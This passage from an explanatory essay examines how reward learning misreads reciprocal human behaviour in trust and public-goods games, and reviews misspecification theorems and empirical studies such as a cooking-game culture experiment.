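If the learner can also adjust β, it does even worse. Its best fit is β = 0, which means that B chooses at random, although both choices were deliberate. With any positive β, raising w makes one choice more likely and the other less likely, and no value of w makes the pair as likely as two coin tosses would.

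With more data, the learner would find some pattern but would still understate how consistent B is. Suppose that B never makes mistakes. He acts as if w were 0.7 after Trust and 0.3 in the control, perhaps because he has some general goodwill as well as reciprocity. Sharing always brings A 8, and B's cost of sharing ranges from 1 to 7 in whole units. After Trust he shares whenever the cost is 5 or less, and in the control whenever it is 2 or less. A learner that does not record which version he was playing sees this:

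| Cost to B of sharing | How often he shares |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Always |
| 3, 4 or 5 | Half the time |
| 6 or 7 | Never |

If each case appears equally often, the best softmax fit has a w of 0.5 and a β of about 1.2. The fit looks reasonable because, as one would expect, sharing becomes less common when B has to give up more. But all the apparent noise in his choices comes from the missing information about A's move. The low β also weakens what the learner infers from B's other choices. If the learner starts out thinking B is equally likely to prefer coffee by one unit or tea by one unit, then seeing him pick coffee raises the probability that he prefers it to only 76%, even though he never picks the drink he likes less.

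### When the partner or the rules change

So far, the learner has made errors when it moved from one situation to another or combined several situations. But people often learn a reward function in order to apply it to a new situation, because they want to know what would happen if things were arranged differently.

Suppose a market designer observes the trust game and sees that Bs share 80% of the time, but many As still choose Out and receive 5. The designer calculates that these As would average 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 if they trusted B, and changes the rules so that every A has to. If Bs behave as they do in the control, they now share 20% of the time, and As average 1.6 instead of the 5 they would get by choosing Out. The learner's reward function was accurate under the old rules, but the new rules removed the voluntary trust that Bs were responding to.

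Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that how often responders reject the same offer also depends on what else the proposer could have offered. A learner with a fixed weight of −0.33 predicts the same response to an offer of 2 out of 10 whatever the alternatives were.

Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad (2005), in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, review similar findings. In an experiment by Blount (1995), responders accepted low offers more often when the offers were randomly generated than when another participant had chosen them. Charness and Rabin (2002) removed the first part of some games, leaving the second player with the same options, and often saw substantially different choices. Other studies, including two that Bolton and others published in 1998, seem to favour preferences that do not depend on what the other player did. Cox and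 colleagues think that most of the evidence supports reciprocity.

### Adding history to the state

An engineer might reply that the designers simply gave the learner a poor description of the situation. The state in a Markov decision process can include anything that has already happened, so they could record A's move there and assign sharing a different reward after voluntary trust than in the control.

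This repairs the fit. With β = 1, the learner assigns sharing a reward 1.39 higher than keeping after voluntary trust and 1.39 lower in the control, and predicts both rates exactly. It also no longer treats the difference between the two versions as noise.

The drawback is that every history now needs its own data. Each round of the trust game can end in three ways, so ten rounds with the same partner can produce 59,049 (3^10) different histories. B will never experience most of them, so the designers have to decide which histories count as similar, which requires a theory of what B is responding to.

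In one such theory, Cox and colleagues treat the weight on the other person's payoff, w, as an emotional state, positive when someone feels grateful and negative when he feels resentful. The weight depends on relative status and on how well the other player has treated him. To measure that treatment, they take the largest payoff he can guarantee himself after the other player's move and subtract what he could have guaranteed himself after a neutral move. They can then divide the result by the difference between the most and the least that the other player's move could have let him guarantee himself. If Out is the neutral move in the trust game, B can guarantee himself 12 after Trust and 5 after Out, so the measure is (12 − 5)/(12 − 5) = 1. In the control, A cannot affect what B gets, so the measure is 0. If w rises from below 0.5 to above it as the measure goes from 0 to 1, B will share in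 the trust game and keep in the control.

This measure is much better than a separate number for every history because we can calculate it for a game B has never played. Cox and colleagues estimated their model on six existing data sets and found effects of reciprocity, status and what people regard as rightfully theirs. In one of the games, where two firms choose their output in turn, the second mover's choice depended on how generous the first had been. But someone still has to decide which move is neutral, and although Out is an obvious candidate in the trust game, other games may not have one.

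Levine summarises history in a different way, as evidence about the other person's character. If aᵢ is a player's own altruism and aⱼ is how altruistic he thinks the other player is, the weight he puts on her money is

(aᵢ + λaⱼ) / (1 + λ),

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much her character matters to him. Suppose λ is 1 and B's own altruism is 0.4. If he takes A's trust as a sign that her altruism is 0.8, the weight is 0.6 and he shares. If he knows nothing about her in the control and assumes a value of 0, the weight is 0.2 and he keeps the money. With the mix of types he inferred mainly from ultimatum games, Levine could explain the early rounds of another bargaining experiment reasonably well, and public goods contributions less exactly.

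Both summaries fit B's two choices, but they make different predictions if A is an old friend whose character he already knows. Under Levine's formula, he would learn nothing new from her trust, so he would treat her the same whether she chose to trust him or had to. In the model of Cox and colleagues, her choice would still affect how he treats her. A reward table with one entry for each version of the game cannot distinguish between the two models.

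### Whose history?

The learner also has to record the history as B understands it, which may differ from what happened. *Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable* tested this by adding accidents to the trust game. The computer had a 25% chance of reversing the first mover's choice, and the second mover never found out whether it had. A second mover who got to decide could therefore be facing someone who had tried to opt out.

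In this version, 11 of 20 second movers (55%) cooperated. The experimenters interpret this as second movers giving the first mover the benefit of the doubt. But the sample is small. The rate is statistically compatible with the 64% in the ordinary trust game, and there is only marginal evidence that it is higher than the rate of roughly one third when nobody had chosen to trust the second movers.

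First movers did not seem to expect such charity, since only 34% chose to trust, compared with 50% in the ordinary game. By Bayes' rule, a second mover who got to decide had about a 61% chance of facing someone who had really trusted him. If the learner's state included the first mover's true choice, it would contain something the second mover could not have reacted to. If it included only the fact that the second mover got to decide, this game would look the same as the one with the coin. The state needs to include how likely the second mover thought it was that the first mover had meant to trust him, which is a belief rather than an event.

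### The same history with different expectations

Even if the designers have recorded everything B saw, his choice could still depend on what he thinks A expected when she moved. He might think she put the chance of sharing at three quarters rather than one half. The weight he puts on her payoff would then fall from 0.55 to 0.44 if he is reciprocal with a Y of 0.22, and rise from 0.40 to 0.60 if he is guilt-averse with a θ of 0.8. Both changes cross the threshold of 0.5.

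Whether an action is kind or unkind can even depend on what the person taking it expected. In an example from Battigalli and Dufwenberg, the first player (she) can end the game, which leaves the second player (he) with 5, or let him choose how to divide 10. If he takes, he gets 9 and she gets 1. If he gives, he gets 1 and she gets 9. If she let him choose expecting him to take, she was offering him 9 instead of 5, which is kind. If she expected him to give, she was trying to leave him with 1, which is unkind. So after the same move, the altruism weight that a reciprocal second player puts on her money can be anything from −2Y to 2Y. A learner that had recorded only the move would have to average over these cases.

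The learner would have to model beliefs even if it had a history complete enough to include the causes of people's expectations, which may be possible in principle. B's idea of what A expects could come from the town he grew up in, a story he once heard or the look on her face. The learner would therefore need a record of his life and a theory of how it shaped his beliefs.

The rules of the game, everyone's preferences and the relevant past may still not determine what the players expect. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) works through an example from Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti in which one player submits a proposal that goes at random to one of two others. One of them always prefers to reject. The other gets a utility of 1 from rejecting. His utility from accepting is 6 times the probability of acceptance that he thinks the proposer expects, so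 he is happier to accept when he thinks the proposer is confident.

If everyone expects him to accept, the overall chance of acceptance is one half, because half the proposals go to the player who rejects. Accepting is then worth 3 to him, so he accepts. If everyone expects him to reject, accepting is worth nothing, so he rejects. In another equilibrium, he accepts a third of the time. A learner that assigns the player a fixed reward for each action would infer opposite preferences from watching one group in each of the first two equilibria, although his utility function is the same in both.

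To include beliefs properly, Kwiatkowska and colleagues extend a kind of game that unfolds over several states, so that rewards can depend on players' actions and on what players believe about one another's actions in the current state. Solving such a game means finding actions and beliefs that are consistent with each other, which is computationally harder than finding an ordinary equilibrium. Their method computes behaviour from known utilities, whereas a learner has to infer the utilities from behaviour and must also consider that the people it watches might be in any of several equilibria.

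A choice can also depend on what other people will learn afterwards, which cannot be part of the history before the choice. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a model by Bernheim in which people choose how brightly to dress. Each person has a favourite brightness but also wants others to think that his taste is close to the fashionable one. Everyone may wear the fashionable brightness if tastes stay private, but a person whose true taste will be revealed anyway has no reason to pretend and wears what he likes. His wardrobe and his past are the same in both cases. Similarly, if B minds being blamed, his choice could depend on whether A will ever find out what he did.

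Another limitation of using a separate reward for each history is that it compares only the options within that history. B's choices after Trust show how much he prefers sharing to keeping, but not whether he likes being trusted. Suppose he can take 9 for certain or let A trust him, and he believes A thinks there is a one-half chance he will share. If he has a Y of 0.22 and no guilt, sharing is worth 10.2 to him, including the satisfaction of returning a kindness, so he would rather be trusted. If he has a θ of 1.2 and no reciprocity, he would still share to avoid guilt, but sharing is worth only 8 to him, so he would rather take the 9. This comparison takes both utility formulas at face value, but it shows how a learner could predict B perfectly after every history it had seen and still put him in situations he would prefer to avoid.

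### When a fixed reward is good enough

In some settings, reciprocity can have little effect on choices. Levine examined a market experiment in which assuming that players are selfish worked well. He showed that, because players had little opportunity to transfer money to or from one another, the game had equilibria in which altruism and spite made no difference. Cox and colleagues list other settings where people's own earnings predict behaviour quite well, including some kinds of auction, procurement, searching for a good price, and competitive markets, even when nearly all the gains go to one side.

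If altruistic, selfish and spiteful people all behave the same in a market, their behaviour there carries no information about w. A learner trained on that behaviour could predict it correctly by assuming that w is zero, but this would not be evidence that people are selfish. The learner should therefore not assume that w is zero in other settings.

A fixed weight, or some other fixed preference over who gets what, is also reasonable when one person divides money and nobody else has done anything to respond to. Cox and colleagues fitted choices of this kind with an outcome-based utility function and found some altruism even there. Anonymity may also reduce the problem. Cox and colleagues cite experiments with 692 participants in which reciprocity had a significant effect in the trust game under ordinary laboratory conditions, but not when decisions were anonymous even to the experimenters.

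The exact weight hardly matters when sharing costs B much less than it brings A. If sharing cost B only 1 and still brought A 8, either learner would be right to expect B to share. A learner using the weight of 0.33 inferred from the control would predict that he shares 83% of the time, and one using the weight of 0.67 inferred from the trust game would predict 99%.

A fixed weight can also be safe where reciprocity is strong, as long as the things B responds to stay the same. If he deals only with people who have chosen to trust him, under the same rules and with similar expectations, a w of 0.67 will keep predicting his behaviour correctly. The learner cannot detect that the weight depends on these conditions, because it has no data on his behaviour without them.

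## How far can a wrong model of behaviour mislead a reward learner?

Every reward learner relies on a simplified model of how people act, so it matters how wrong that model can be before the inferred reward becomes useless. Answers so far come from theorems, simulations and a little human data. Most of this work concerns people acting alone, so the applications to A and B below are worked examples rather than published results.

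### When a wrong model still gives a usable reward

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that has unlimited data but assumes the wrong model of how a person's reward function produces her behaviour. The learner looks for a reward function that would produce the same behaviour under its assumed model. The model is robust to this error if, for every possible true reward function, any reward function the learner could find is equivalent to the true one. The definition also requires that the learner would succeed if its model were correct, and that the person never does anything the model rules out.

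Skalse and Abate use two standards for when two reward functions are equivalent. The weaker standard requires them to make the same policies best, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | When the learner gets the best policies right | When it gets the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| People always take the best action | Only if the model is exactly right | No guarantee, even if the model is right |
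| Softmax choice | If people take every action sometimes and the best ones most often | If only β is wrong |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple condition | If only the weight on varied behaviour is wrong |

The result on β is consistent with the finding that overestimating β is damaging, because the two concern different amounts of data. With unlimited data, a learner that assumes a β of 3 for a woman whose true β is 1 infers that she prefers coffee by a third of a unit instead of one unit, but it still ranks coffee first. With little data, the same learner becomes confident too soon.

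A wrong β also misleads a learner that fixes the value of a person's own money in advance, as in the earlier calculation of altruism weights. For second movers whose partners had no decision to make, that calculation gave a weight of 0.95 with a β of 1 and 0.54 with a β of 0.1. Both weights correctly imply that defecting was the more common choice, but only the higher one implies that these people would give up $7 to bring someone else $10.

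Whether B meets the condition for softmax choice depends on what we count as his true reward. In the control, where A has no choice, he acts as if her money were worth a third of his own. If that is his true reward, Keep is his best option in the trust game too. But he shares there 80% of the time, so he violates the condition, and the learner can be wrong even about which option is best for him. If his true reward includes the satisfaction of returning A's kindness, Share is his best option after Trust, and he meets the condition as long as the learner records A's move as part of the state.

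Even this depends on B's beliefs staying the same. Skalse and Abate assume that reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and that the person's policy is fixed. If B changes his mind about what A expects while the recorded state stays the same, the learner has no single true reward function to find.

### Small errors and opposite rewards

Testing only whether two reward functions are equivalent doesn't distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They first remove differences that do not affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping. Two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and at distance 1 if they rank them in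 opposite orders. Most pairs are close to 0.5. A small distance also limits how much true reward a person can lose if a system switches to a policy that the inferred reward ranks higher.

Skalse and Abate prove that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including softmax choice, a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For example, if β is 1, a woman who prefers coffee to tea by 0.01 units picks coffee 50.25% of the time, and a woman who prefers tea by 0.01 units picks coffee 49.75% of the time. They behave almost identically, but their reward functions are at distance 1, so a tiny error in the model is enough to make a learner mistake one woman's reward function for the other's.

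Skalse and Abate concede that this example is not very worrying on its own, because few people have preferences so close to indifference. But they show that requiring rewards to have some minimum size does not solve the problem, because potential shaping can make the numbers in a reward function large while the differences that affect behaviour stay tiny.

B's pooled data come close to this case. If they contain slightly more trust games than controls, a learner infers an altruism weight just above 0.5 and concludes that he prefers to share. With slightly more controls, the inferred weight falls just below 0.5 and the learner concludes that he prefers to keep the money.

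Mistakes about the environment can mislead the learner just as much. Take again the commuter who catches the bus half the time and values the walk to the stop at 5 on average and a taxi at 3. Suppose the learner's model puts her chance of catching the bus at 51%. The learner could fit her behaviour by assigning 250 to catching the bus and −250 to missing it, which averages 5 at that rate. At the true rate of 50%, these rewards average 0, so a system that later corrected the rate but kept the rewards would choose the taxi for her.

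Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard models of behaviour, a learner that is even slightly wrong about the environment or the discount rate may infer a reward that is no closer to the true one than an unrelated reward function would be.

The learner goes this wrong about the commuter only if it chooses a bizarre reward function. Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness covers the worst case, so a single strange pair of reward functions can break the guarantee. They suggest that limiting the reward functions the learner considers might avoid some of these results, provided the true one is still included. That is hard to ensure for reciprocal people. Limiting the learner to reward functions that add a person's own money to w times the other person's excludes the bizarre ones, but also excludes B's real preferences.

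### Mistakes about the available options

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had, an error known as choice-set misspecification. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied how this error affects reward learning and, according to Skalse and Abate, found that the effects can be catastrophic.

For example, suppose the Keep button is broken, so B has to share every time, but the learner's model wrongly assumes he could have kept the money. Under the softmax formula, raising w always makes sharing more likely, so the learner infers the highest w in the range it considers.

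To understand a reciprocal person, B, the learner also needs to know the options of the other player, A. B judges A's kindness by what else A could have done, so a learner that knows B's options but not A's may mistake a forced move for a kind one.

### When a better model does help

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they begin with a negative result. They measure the error in a behavioural model by its KL divergence from the person's actual behaviour, which is zero if the model gives every action its true probability and increases as the model's probabilities get worse. They prove that a learner can get a person's reward badly wrong even if the person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts. This can happen for any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model and any set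 of observations.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Her taste is also measured from 0 to 1, where 0 means she likes low numbers and 1 means she likes high ones. The learner sees her pick 1 and infers that her taste is close to 1. Her taste is actually close to 0, but she picked 1 because she greatly overrates a tiny interval around it. The interval can be so small that her behaviour as a whole hardly differs from what the learner's model predicts.

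Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the person's quirk has to coincide exactly with the data. They go on to prove that, under two conditions,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

The average on the right covers the situations the person encounters, weighted by how often she encounters them. The first condition is that the data would identify a single best reward if the learner had the right model. The second is that both the person's behaviour and the model are strongly log-concave, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against a reward parameter, bends downwards by at least c everywhere.

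The condition is roughly that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, should not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. Hong and colleagues note that sensible behaviour can violate this condition, as in a small navigation task where going up is best if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

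Reciprocity need not violate either condition. Suppose we count B's weight in the control, 0.33, as his true altruism and treat his response to trust as a bias that adds a fixed amount to the value of sharing. If w can range from 0 to 1, c is about 0.07. For someone with that altruism, the learner's model predicts sharing 20% of the time after Trust, but B shares 80% of the time. The KL divergence is therefore 0.83, which limits the squared error to at most about 23, but the squared error can't exceed 1 anyway because w lies between 0 and 1. The actual squared error, from inferring 0.67 instead of 0.33, is 0.12.

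The bound is correct but gives no useful guarantee here. If trust raised B's rate of sharing only from 20% to 25%, the inferred weight would be off by 0.04, so weak reciprocity causes little error in this example.

Hong and colleagues also ran simulations in three small grid worlds, where simulated people could take a nearby reward of 1 or a dangerous route to a reward of 3. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated this chance, and others were too short-sighted. Further simulations used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. In all of these simulations, small errors in the model of behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward.

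In a test with human data, the team trained a policy to imitate the combined play of ten people in Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The team treated the imitation as the true human behaviour and gave the learner a model that began as near-perfect play and moved towards the imitation in steps. The error in the learned reward fell as the model got closer to the imitation.

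This is encouraging, but the model moved straight towards the correct answer, so we cannot tell from this test what happens if a model improves in one way and stays wrong in another, for example by allowing for generosity but not reciprocity.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues' measure of reward error because a small numerical difference can reverse a person's preferences, while a large one can leave them unchanged. In the trust game, changing w from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the better option from Keep to Share, but changing it from 0.67 to 0.99 still favours Share. Skalse and Abate also object that more than one reward function usually fits real data, and that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limitations.

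The two sets of theorems are compatible because one describes the worst case and the other describes the average case when the conditions hold.

### A preference or a mistake?

A learner could try to infer the behavioural model and the reward together, instead of assuming the model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that behaviour alone is not enough to do this. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions.

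Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give a short version of the proof. We can pair any reward function with a planner that ignores the reward and always does what the person did. This pair fits the data perfectly, and no amount of further data can rule out all such pairs. A person who maximises a reward function also behaves the same as one who minimises its negative. Skalse and Abate note that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann's results, a learner that favours simple explanations still faces such degenerate solutions.

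B's behaviour has at least two plausible explanations of this sort. He may value returning kindness and plan well. Or he may care only about money, but share because he mistakenly thinks he will meet A again and wants her to keep trusting him. Both explanations predict that he shares after Trust and keeps the money in the control. A system acting on his behalf should share in the first case, but in the second it should tell him that he will not meet her again.

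Shah and colleagues tested whether a few extra assumptions would make the problem solvable. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and tried two methods. In the first, the learner was given the true reward for some tasks and used this to infer the person's biases. In the second, the learner started with a model of a near-optimal person and then adjusted it. Both methods used a neural network as the planner.

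The test used 12 kinds of simulated people moving around random 14-by-14 grids. Some planned perfectly, while others gave in to temptation, looked only a few steps ahead or misjudged risks. Half of them also made softmax errors. The researchers measured what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward.

| How the learner modelled people | Average share of the maximum reward |
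|---|---|
| Assumed that they always take the best action | 67.0% |
| Assumed softmax choice | 79.7% |
| Learned their biases from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned their biases, starting from near-optimal planning | 86.4% |
| Learned their biases with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming a fixed model, but the neural network planned imperfectly. When the simulated people planned perfectly, a learner with an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the learner that used tasks with known rewards earned 86.9%.

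The learner with no starting point also illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. It predicted 72.4% of the same perfect planners' moves on new grids, the best result of any method, but earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. The learner with the exact planner predicted only 25.7% of the moves. Several moves were often equally good, so these scores are hard to compare with perfect prediction, but they show that predictive accuracy can be a poor guide to whether the reward is right.

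The extra assumptions might not help with B. A learner that assumes he is close to optimal still needs information about whether returning kindness is one of his goals. Tasks with known rewards help only if someone knows what he wants in those tasks. If the designers count only the money he receives as his reward, the learner will treat his generosity towards people who trust him as a planning error and leave it out of the reward it infers.

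### People who act with an observer in mind

People may also behave differently because they know that someone is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish literal people, who pursue their goal, from pedagogic people, who also try to teach an observer what the goal is. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes it is learning from.

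In one of their examples, travelling on the pavement is known to be allowed, and a robot has to learn whether crossing the grass is allowed too. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If it is not, suppose both stay on the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is fine and sees someone walk on the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to one third, and a pedagogic robot lowers it to zero. If the person is literal and the grass is fine, the pedagogic robot is certain of something false. If the person is pedagogic, the literal robot only learns less than it could have.

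Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff, a literal robot with a pedagogic person always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. This follows from comparing each pair with a literal robot and a literal person. If the person starts to teach, she adapts to the literal robot, so the result is at least as good. If instead the robot wrongly assumes that she is teaching, the result cannot improve, because a literal robot was already the best response to a literal person.

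They tested this on data from an experiment in which 60 online participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group also earned whatever a second person scored after watching them, which gave them a reason to teach. Some of them walked back and forth over safe tiles to show that the tiles were safe.

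As predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, but not significantly. Milli and Dragan found evidence that this happened because people vary in how much they teach. Performance did not change when the robot could estimate how pedagogic each person was.

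The proof applies to people who adapt to the robot for the sake of a shared payoff, while B is responding to A. These results therefore don't show that a learner should make the simpler assumption, that B has a fixed altruism weight, until it has evidence of reciprocity.

In the trust game, mistaking a purely reciprocal B for one with a fixed weight can mislead the learner as much as the reverse. Suppose the learner has seen B share 80% of the time after Trust and has to predict how often he will share in the control. With β = 1, a purely reciprocal B would share only about 2% of the time there, while a B with a fixed weight would still share 80% of the time. A learner that assumes the wrong model is therefore off by about 78 percentage points in either case.

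## What has reward learning found when run on people playing with others?

Only a few studies have run reward learning, or something close to it, on people interacting with others. Among them, one used a cooking game in which players could share ingredients, another used a game of repeated contributions to a common fund, and a third used a television game show. People in these games often seemed to be responding to one another's actions, but none of the three models was built to recognise every kind of response.

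### Sharing onions with a stranger

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, asked whether an AI system could learn a community's values by watching its members, much as a child does. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs work on separate sides of a kitchen. Each soup takes three onions and earns the chef who delivers it 10 points. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right must walk much further for them. The left-hand chef can leave an onion on a counter between the two sides. This saves the other chef a walk but takes time that the helper could have spent on her own soups.

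The participants were 300 US adults, 190 of them White and 110 Latino, who each played three one-minute rounds. They had the easy side in the first and third rounds and the hard side in the second. Their partner was always a computer program, although they did not know this. When the program had the hard side, it called for help every time it walked past the counter empty-handed. In the second round, the program gave onions to a random half of the participants and nothing to the rest.

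In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants shared 0.14. By the third round, the people who had received help were sharing about twice as much as they had at the start, while the others had hardly changed. Everyone had spent a round on the hard side, so sympathy from having done the longer walk cannot explain the difference. Oliveira and colleagues tested each group's change separately, not the difference between the two changes. But the change was much clearer among those who had received help (an F statistic of 26.9) than among the others (0.6), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

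The effect was also large compared with the cultural difference the learner was meant to detect. Across all participants, sharing in the first round averaged about 0.18 onions per soup. If the people who later received help started near that average, doubling their sharing added roughly 0.18 onions per soup, while the gap between the two cultural groups was 0.10.

This may not be reciprocity in the strict sense. Participants may have been repaying someone they thought was the same partner, or passing the kindness on to a new one. They may also have concluded from the second round that players of this game are expected to share.

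### What the cooking-game learner could represent

Oliveira and colleagues trained the learner only on the first round. They cut the recordings into 2,958 short sequences, each beginning when a participant picked up an onion and ending when she put it in her own pot or on the shared counter. About one in six ended on the counter. A neural network assigned a reward to every moment, and training adjusted the network until an agent that maximised this reward spent its time in the same situations as the participants had.

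The network computed the reward from 18 numbers, which described where the chef was and which way she was facing, whether either chef was holding an onion, and whether there were onions on the counter or in the pot. None recorded whether the other player had helped her earlier or had just called for help. The trained agent would therefore share just as much after a round with no help as after a round of generous help, and it could not have reproduced the experiment's result.

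In the first round, as in the control version of the trust game, nobody had anything to repay yet, so a learner trained on that round could not mistake repayment for generosity. But for the same reason, it underestimates what these people will do for someone after being helped.

Oliveira and colleagues then tested whether the rewards carried over to new situations. In six rearranged kitchens, the reward learned from Latino participants always favoured sharing more than the one learned from White participants. They also built a donation problem without a kitchen, in which an agent with 5 units of money and a regular salary decides at each step whether to give 1 unit to a poorer agent. Both agents face unpredictable expenses. The team treated an onion as one example of a resource and carried over two of the learned values by hand. With the value of having the resource oneself set to 1, the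 value of the other agent having it was 0.27 for the Latino-trained agent and 0.08 for the White-trained one. The Latino-trained agent donated more often.

The sizes of these two values depend on the learner as well as on the participants, although the values closely resemble altruism weights. The Latino group shared 1.7 times as much as the White group, but its value for the other agent was 3.4 times as high. No people played the donation game, and Oliveira and colleagues say that a test with human players could reveal that the agents are misaligned with the groups they learned from.

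When they first met a partner who kept asking for onions, members of one group handed over more than members of the other. This does not establish that the learner acquired "altruistic values", since those who gave more may have cared about the partner, wanted to make up for an unfair kitchen, or found it awkward to ignore a request. Participants received the same payment whatever they scored, so helping lowered their score but not their pay. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the groups might have differed less or more if money had been at stake, and that they did not measure what participants believed about their partner.

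Culture may not fully explain the gap either. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and Oliveira and colleagues note that gender and political leaning may also influence sharing. They also cite Cronk's finding that Maasai men play the trust game differently when the experimenter describes it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, so a reward learned under one description of a game may not apply under another.

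The same recordings could support a better test. A learner trained on the third round, with an extra input for whether the participant had received help, could assign sharing one value for those who had and another for those who hadn't. Because participants received help at random, the difference between the two values would estimate how strongly people respond to it. It would not show whether they respond out of gratitude or because they now think others expect more of them.

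### Most people say they would match the group

Economists have studied such responses most thoroughly in public goods games. Each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all the players, whether or not they contributed. Suppose there are four players and each token in the fund pays every player 0.4. A player who contributes a token loses 0.6, and the other three gain 1.2 between them. If she puts a fixed altruism weight w on the others' money, she contributes when w is above 0.5, the same threshold as in the trust game.

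This condition does not include the other players' contributions. Those contributions affect how much she earns, but not what contributing one more token costs her or brings to the others. A person with a fixed weight should therefore contribute the same amount whether the others give everything or nothing.

In the strategy method, participants state in advance how much they would contribute for each average amount the others might give. Thöni and Volk (2018) reviewed studies that used this method and found that 61.3% of participants were conditional cooperators, whose contributions depend on what the others give. Another 19.2% were free riders, who contribute nothing, and 10.4% were "triangle" cooperators, whose contributions rise with the others' up to a point and then fall.

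Conditional cooperation rules out a fixed weight, but it does not establish reciprocity. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes will also tend to match the group, because giving less than the others leaves her richer than them and giving more leaves her poorer. Her preference is about outcomes, so it would produce the same behaviour if a computer had set the others' contributions.

Some researchers doubt that people care much about matching others' contributions. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, give a larger role to players learning which choices earn them money. Contributions usually start well above zero and decline over repeated rounds. If players gradually discover that giving less earns them more, and do so at about the same pace, their contributions will fall together. A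 reward-learning algorithm could then find a correlation between a player's contributions and her group's even if she ignored what the others gave.

### Fitting two intentions to repeated contributions

*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) applied reward learning to 50,390 public-goods decisions by 2,938 people, collected from published experiments. After every round, players learned the average contribution of the others in their group. Earlier attempts to sort players into types had left between a fifth and a third of behaviour unexplained, often labelling it "confused" or "other". Hausladen and colleagues suspected that this unexplained behaviour followed a pattern.

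Hausladen and colleagues first grouped players whose contributions had a similar shape over time, even if the changes came in different rounds. This method can group a player who stops contributing in round 4 with one who stops in round 7, whereas a round-by-round comparison would tend to separate them. For each group, they then fitted a model in which a person switches between two reward functions, which they call intentions. They labelled one intention cooperative and the other defecting after seeing which contributions went with each.

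The state in this model is the others' average contribution, so the reward depends on it as well as on the player's own contribution. Both are divided into five ranges, and each reward function assigns a number to every combination. One reward function is enough to describe a conditional cooperator. It would give high contributions a high reward when the others give a lot and a low reward when they do not.

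The probability of switching from one reward function to the other depends only on which function is currently active, not on what the group has just done. The model can therefore represent a person responding to the group within one intention, but not changing intention because of what the group did.

In the standard 10-round games, this approach produced six groups. One was lasting free riders, and two were people who kept contributing. Members of a fourth group started with nearly full contributions, then abruptly stopped contributing for good, which could happen in any round. Hausladen and colleagues compare them to players who cooperate until someone lets them down and then never do so again, which would be a strong form of negative reciprocity. A fifth group cut back more gradually and mostly gave nothing by the final rounds.

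The remaining group switched back and forth between intentions, often from one round to the next. Hausladen and colleagues call its members Switchers and find them in games of other lengths too. They apply the label to a whole group if its members' inferred intentions in successive rounds are almost unrelated, the estimated chance of changing intention is above 35% per round, and the more likely intention reverses at least about once every four rounds. Such groups contained 628 people, or 21.4%.

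That percentage is approximate because many of the Switchers in the 10-round games would have fitted another group about as well. Hausladen and colleagues measured how much closer each person was to their own group than to the nearest alternative, on a scale from −1 to 1, and these Switchers averaged 0.00.

The share of Switchers also isn't directly comparable with the 61.3% of conditional cooperators, because the strategy method records what a person would do in many situations, while a repeated game records what they did in the few that arose. Hausladen and colleagues get a similar figure, 58.4%, by counting everyone who contributed between 10% and 90% of the maximum in the first round as a conditional cooperator. But nobody had seen anyone else's contribution at that point, so this count would include someone who always gives half, whatever the others do.

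The types also overlap. In the 7-round games, 75% of players were conditional cooperators by the first-round measure and 41% were Switchers, so at least 16% must have been both.

### Could the switching be a reply?

Switchers responded only weakly to their groups. The correlation between their contributions and the others' average was 0.14, compared with 0.41 for everyone else. Most Switchers were in groups where there was little to respond to, so the low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems against reading their switches as reciprocity.

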